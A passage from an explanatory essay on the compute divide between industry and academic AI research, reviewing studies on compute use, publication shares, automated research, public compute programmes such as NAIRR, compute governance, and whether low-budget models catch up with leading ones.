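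This doesn't necessarily contradict the survey, because Besiroglu and colleagues measured the hardware's peak speed and the survey measured hours of use. Academics could have run slower chips for just as long.

The gap is widest for the largest models. From a dataset of 650 notable machine learning models, Besiroglu and colleagues identified those in the top quarter for compute among models of their time. Academic labs produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, 16 came from industry alone and one came from academia alone. Even here, compute was not the only obstacle, because large clusters need specialized engineers, whom few academic groups have.

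Besiroglu and colleagues also improved on the comparison of abstracts by following 25 subfields of machine learning, with about 1.2 million publications, from 2012 to 2021. When compute-related terms in a subfield's abstracts rose by 10%, the share of papers from purely academic teams fell by 1.73%, and by 2.76% in language modeling. However, their list of terms includes "GPT", "Megatron" and "Gshard", the names of company models. A subfield with more company papers will tend to score higher on this list whether or not compute kept academics out. They report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to the list.

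In a more recent study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified 5,889 papers about foundation models at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are large models that other people can adapt to many tasks. Far more of the papers had a senior author from academia than from a company. The median accepted paper used only four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more.

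They found no strong link between the amount of compute a paper used and whether its senior author worked in academia or industry, although industry dominated among the papers that used the most. Papers from institutions with more computing power tended to get more citations, but the link was weaker for the number of GPUs alone. The link with citations may partly reflect reputation, since famous labs have more chips and more readers. At ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences to publish its rejected papers, accepted papers used somewhat more compute on average, but the distributions for accepted and rejected papers were very similar.

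Only about 17% of the papers stated how many GPUs they used, and Hao and colleagues relied on a language model to find the figures. They also surveyed authors, and could compare the survey answers with the papers in 140 cases. Authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper indicated in 46% of these cases, and fewer in 15%. The true median number of GPUs may well be higher than four.

A small lab can publish with four GPUs because it doesn't have to train a model from scratch. Researchers most often used Meta's LLaMA models, which anyone can download. Only 13% of the papers focused on pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model, and those used significantly more GPUs than the rest. So compute seems to limit who can build large models much more than who can publish at a top conference. This is a weaker claim than Ahmed and Wahed's, though conditions between 2012 and 2019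 may have been different, with fewer ready-made models to build on.

### Can compute replace researchers?

The survey treats talent and compute as separate inputs, which made sense in 2022. AI companies now report that their own systems speed up their research. If an AI system can do part of a researcher's job, a lab with spare chips can run more copies of it, and compute becomes a partial substitute for talent.

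Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, while if it is below 1, the scarce input limits output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for research compute and labor at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They based the estimate on how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

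Their two models gave opposite answers. The basic model's estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and people are good substitutes. The alternative model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, so each experiment gets more expensive as models grow. Its estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

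Neither number is very reliable. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption especially weakens the alternative model, because it makes the number of large experiments a company can run the same every year. The data also mostly predate AI systems that do research, so they show only whether more chips could make up for fewer people when people were still doing the work.

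Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the newer situation, in which compute runs automated researchers. Research consists of many tasks, and AI can do a share α of them. L is the number of human researchers, and X is the amount of work the AI systems can do, measured in researchers. As long as AI labor is plentiful enough for people to leave the automated tasks to it, research output is:

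R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The symbol σ is again an elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, so more work on one task can't easily make up for a shortage of work on another. Even with unlimited compute, output could not exceed L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), because people would have to do the remaining tasks.

The model describes a single AI developer, but the formula can also compare two labs. Suppose each has ten researchers and the same AI system, which can do half of all research tasks. The first lab has enough compute to do the work of ten automated researchers, and the second has enough for a hundred. The first lab's output is 20 and the second's is about 43, so ten times the compute roughly doubles the output. Unlimited compute would raise the second lab's output only to about 59. If the AI system could do 90% of the tasks,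 the second lab's output would reach about 110, but the first's would stay at 20 because it has too little compute to use the extra ability.

In this model, compute matters more as AI takes over more of the work, and the lab with few chips gains nothing from the better system. The comparison probably understates the richer lab's advantage, because Tadepalli leaves out the compute that labs need to run experiments and train models.

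## How has the paper been used in policy debates, and does its picture still hold?

Ahmed and Wahed concluded from their estimates that if universities were losing ground for lack of compute, governments might have to provide it through a "national research cloud", a publicly funded computing service for academics. Ahmed and Wahed took the idea from computer scientists who were already campaigning for it, so their paper mainly added some evidence.

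In their 2023 Science article with Neil Thompson of MIT, Ahmed and Wahed reported that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one industry coauthor in 2020, up from 22% in 2000, and that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, a follow-up for policymakers, repeats both comparisons. Companies were building almost all of the largest models, but 62% of conference papers still had no industry coauthor.

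Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson left the claim about lower-ranked universities out of the main text. Later writers have mostly left it out too, and "compute divide" now usually means a divide between industry and academia as a whole. The three also changed the goal, writing that policymakers should make sure academia has enough capacity to audit companies' models or build alternatives in the public interest, rather than aim for it to do a particular share of AI research. The 2020 paper's concern with how many organizations take part has largely disappeared, because a few well-equipped public laboratories could meet the new goal even if hundreds of universities never published at NeurIPS again.

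### The case for public compute

The American version of the research cloud is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). In 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. Brookings calls that sum modest compared with what companies spend. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, opened a pilot in January 2024 with computing time from federal agencies and donations from companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits.

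NSF funded further AI infrastructure in 2026, but on a much smaller scale than the task force had in mind. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead a new NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026) puts NSF's awards for this center and a data-sharing platform at nearly $60 million. The platform accounts for $24.5 million, which leaves about $35 million for the center. NSF also started a $100 million program of regional AI hubs, beginning with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). The center and the hubs together come to about $135 million, or 5% of the task force's figure.

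NSF describes the hubs as partnerships with state and local governments that will give researchers, students and educators more access to compute. Of these schemes, the hubs come closest to addressing the 2020 paper's concern. A national competition for computing time may well favor applicants with strong publication records, many of them at elite universities, while a regional hub could serve departments that would lose.

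Canada has run a national computing platform for academics since the early 2010s, and demand quickly exceeded supply. According to Brookings, academic requests for GPUs grew 25-fold in about a decade, and in recent years the platform could meet only 20% of them. Researchers have an incentive to request more free computing time than they need, so the 20% figure probably overstates the shortage.

Public supercomputers have not let academics compete at the largest scale. Besiroglu and colleagues identified ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences, as the largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabeled data) from an academically led team. The team had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government facility, but used less than 1% of the compute behind the largest industry model. But the median foundation-model paper in Hao and colleagues' data used only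 four GPUs, so even a modest public cloud could support a lot of ordinary research.

Respondents to CSET's survey considered the shortage of people a bigger problem than the shortage of compute, and more compute alone would not solve it. Brookings therefore also proposes public funding for competitive academic salaries, modeled on the Canada Research Chairs program, and easier immigration for AI researchers.

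### Who can check the companies?

The compute divide also appears in arguments about concentrated power. In many sciences, universities do the basic research and companies turn it into products. Brookings argues that AI is unlikely to follow this pattern because the same work is often both basic research and product development. In 2017, Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and companies were using it in products almost immediately. A company that leads in applied work can therefore also steer basic research, perhaps towards replacing workers when society would gain more from tools that help them.

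Besiroglu and colleagues worry more that models will get too little scrutiny. Companies have some incentive to find flaws in their own models, since a more reliable model sells better. But customers and regulators often can't judge the risks, some harms fall on people who are not customers, and a company that stops to test may lose the market to one that doesn't. Academics are freer to publish unfavorable findings. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, after which one of its Google-employed authors reportedly lost their job.

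They also found that companies share less of their work. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, 81% of all-academic teams released their code. A regression estimated the rate for all-industry teams to be about 32 percentage points lower, at roughly 49%. The sample is small and the estimate is only just statistically significant (p = 0.035), so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

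However, checking a company's model and building a rival to it require different things. Brookings' own example of a successful audit is a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face recognition systems had gender and racial biases. They needed access to the systems and a good set of test photographs, but didn't have to train a competing system. More GPUs would not have helped if the companies had kept outsiders from running the software.

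Besides public compute, Besiroglu and colleagues recommend structured access, in which a company lets outside researchers study a model under controlled conditions without handing it over, and auditing by independent third parties. Both depend on rules about who gets access and what they may publish, because a company that decides who examines its models can exclude its harshest critics.

### Compute as a means of control

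Some people see the concentration of compute as an opportunity to govern AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centers are hard to hide, governments can count chips and withhold them, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. A government could use compute to see who is training powerful models, direct resources towards beneficial projects, or enforce rules. They also warn that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power further.

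Some rules already use compute in this way. US and EU policy has singled out models whose training took more than 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ operations respectively (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*). A regulator could watch five companies capable of training such models much more easily than five hundred universities and startups, where a single careless or malicious developer could cause serious harm. The concentration that Ahmed and Wahed wanted governments to reduce therefore helps make compute governance practical.

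As a compromise, Besiroglu and colleagues propose providing public compute but directing it to work that companies are likely to neglect. They list research on how large models work internally (interpretability), safety and security, high-risk ideas that might lead to new approaches, and open models for problems with little commercial return, such as neglected tropical diseases or languages with few speakers online.

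The boundaries would be hard to police, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research but also makes the model more useful for whatever its owner wants. Someone would have to decide which proposals qualify, and researchers would soon learn to describe their projects in the right terms. At present, though, the danger of supporting research more broadly also looks small, because a program that supports thousands of four-GPU projects does little to spread the ability to train the largest models. Such a program could do a lot for ordinary academic research before the two goals seriously conflict.

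### Democratizing what?

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "democratize". In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger, Ovadya and colleagues distinguish four meanings: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, sharing its profits more widely, and giving more people a say in how it is governed. Progress on one doesn't necessarily bring progress on the others. A company can offer a free chatbot worldwide while a few executives decide how it behaves. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers set during training) lets many people modify the model, but it doesn't give the public a say in whether to release it.

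Ahmed and Wahed adopted a definition of democratization that concerns development: "making it possible for everyone to create artificial intelligence systems". Their data, however, cover only authorship at ten selective conferences. A student who adapts a downloaded model for a local hospital is creating an AI system but would not appear in those data. And if lower-ranked universities won back all the papers they had lost, the public would still have no more control over Google. A research cloud mostly addresses participation in development, so concerns about control over AI need other remedies, such as regulation.

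### Papers since 2020

The 2020 study covers conferences through 2019, before ChatGPT and the boom that followed. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, examine the later years using AI preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. The number of preprints in their data grew from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. They used a language model to classify the authors' employers as academic or industrial.

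Industry's share of the papers hardly changed between 2021 and 2025. The adjusted figures imply that companies took part in about 36% of them in both years. Papers written only by company authors stayed at about 9%, and papers written only by academics at about 64%.

These percentages are less certain than they look, because Maganur and Kejriwal could not classify the employers on 37% of the 2025 papers. They checked 50 of the unclassified papers by hand for each year and assumed the rest followed the same proportions. With samples that small, a real change of five percentage points in either direction could easily go unnoticed. Among the papers they could classify, industry's share fell slightly, from 38% to 35%. The study also can't show whether the 2020 paper's pattern among universities has continued, because preprints differ from papers at selective conferences and the data do not separate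 elite universities from others.

Maganur and Kejriwal also measured how often academics and company researchers write together, by dividing the actual share of joint papers by the share expected if authors teamed up at random. If four out of five authors were academics, a paper with five randomly chosen authors would include both groups 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵). If only 20% of such papers were joint, the ratio would be 0.20/0.67, or about 0.3. In their data the ratio mostly stayed between 0.23 and 0.37, with no lasting rise.

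They suggest the compute divide as a likely reason for the low values. That seems doubtful, because people mostly write papers with colleagues from the same building. Any two groups of organizations, such as French and German universities, would probably score far below 1 even if they had equal computing power. The lack of a trend is more informative, since the index should have fallen over time if the divide were reducing collaboration between the two sides.

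The growth in joint industry-academia papers that accounted for much of the 2020 result may also have ended. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) examined 20,549 papers from AAAI and IJCAI and found that the share of joint papers was flat from 2010 to 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021, and then fell through 2023. Ahmed and Wahed's data stop during the rise, so extending their trend line would have overestimated the share of joint papers in later years.

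### What the papers no longer show

Companies seem to have increased their lead in building AI models even though their share of papers stayed flat. According to the 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023.

One reason may be that the leading companies now publish less of what they know. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the compute used to train it. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. This also affects researchers who study the industry. Gundlach and colleagues had no estimates of training compute for many recent models and had to use the number of parameters instead, which is public only for open models.

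A company's conference papers reflect both how much research it does and how much it is willing to share, which weakens them as a measure of who leads the field. Between 2012 and 2019 the large technology firms were unusually open, partly because publishing helped them recruit, so the rise in corporate participation that Ahmed and Wahed measured may partly be due to greater openness. Since then, more secrecy could have hidden further growth in corporate research.

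Counting authors' affiliations can also miss industry's influence. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied papers with published code in four areas of AI and found that purely academic work still made up most of the literature. But teams with both academic and company members tended to have research questions and ways of working closer to industry's, and their papers and code were more successful. A paper that a professor writes with Microsoft still counts as partly academic, even if the collaboration has changed the professor's research agenda.

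### Will the gap close by itself?

Models that companies give away narrow the gap for academics, and did so well before LLaMA. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and by 2021 about 3% of NeurIPS papers studied or used models in its family, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that developers of cheaper open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have often matched the expensive private ones in less than a year. But wealthy companies train most of these open models too, so universities that build on them depend on the companies continuing to release them.

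Gundlach and colleagues argue that the gap in performance will eventually shrink even for developers with very small budgets, whom they call "meek". They start from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) falls as training compute C grows:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Every doubling of compute reduces the part of the loss above 1.7 by about 10%, so each doubling helps less than the one before. Now suppose two developers both start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ operations. Better chips make each dollar go 1.4 times as far every year, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Both developers benefit from this, so even the one who never spends more than $1,000 on a model has 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. The other also increases spending 3.6-fold a year, which brings the growth to 14-fold. After t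 years the gap in loss is:

0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it has fallen to about 0.09, even though the richer developer by then spends over $300 million on a model and the other still spends $1,000.

The evidence so far is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models with a low price per use had nearly caught up with the best ones on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. When they compared models by size, the gap seemed constant or growing. The argument also assumes that everyone gets the better algorithms. If the leading companies keep their improvements secret, small developers catch up more slowly.

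A more basic problem is that a small gap in loss may be a large gap in usefulness. Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three of the earlier paper's authors, show that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures performance. If the measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, the gap always closes eventually. If it has no limit, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows extremely slowly.

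Two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose a small developer's model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and a large company's on 0.1%, and that some years later these rates have fallen to 0.1% and 0.001%.

| Measure | Small developer, before | Company, before | Small developer, after | Company, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing a 10-step task | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
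| Steps completed with a 50% chance of no mistake | 69 | 693 | 693 | 69,300 |

The company's lead on the short task shrinks from almost nine percentage points to one, while its lead in task length grows from about 600 steps to more than 68,000. A hospital that wants an AI system to sort letters would soon find the cheap model good enough, but a laboratory that wants one to run a year-long research project might still need the expensive model. Even where the gap eventually closes, it can widen for years first, and a tiny lead may be enough to win a winner-takes-all contest.

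In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a slide presentation of the argument, Thompson notes that if small models become highly capable, both developing countries and cybercriminals will have better tools. Some dangerous abilities, such as reliably guiding a novice through making a weapon, have a threshold beyond which further improvement adds little to the harm. Fogelson and colleagues expect restrictions on compute to delay the spread of these abilities but not prevent it. Where further improvement remains useful, the same restrictions or a company's larger budget could preserve a lead indefinitely.
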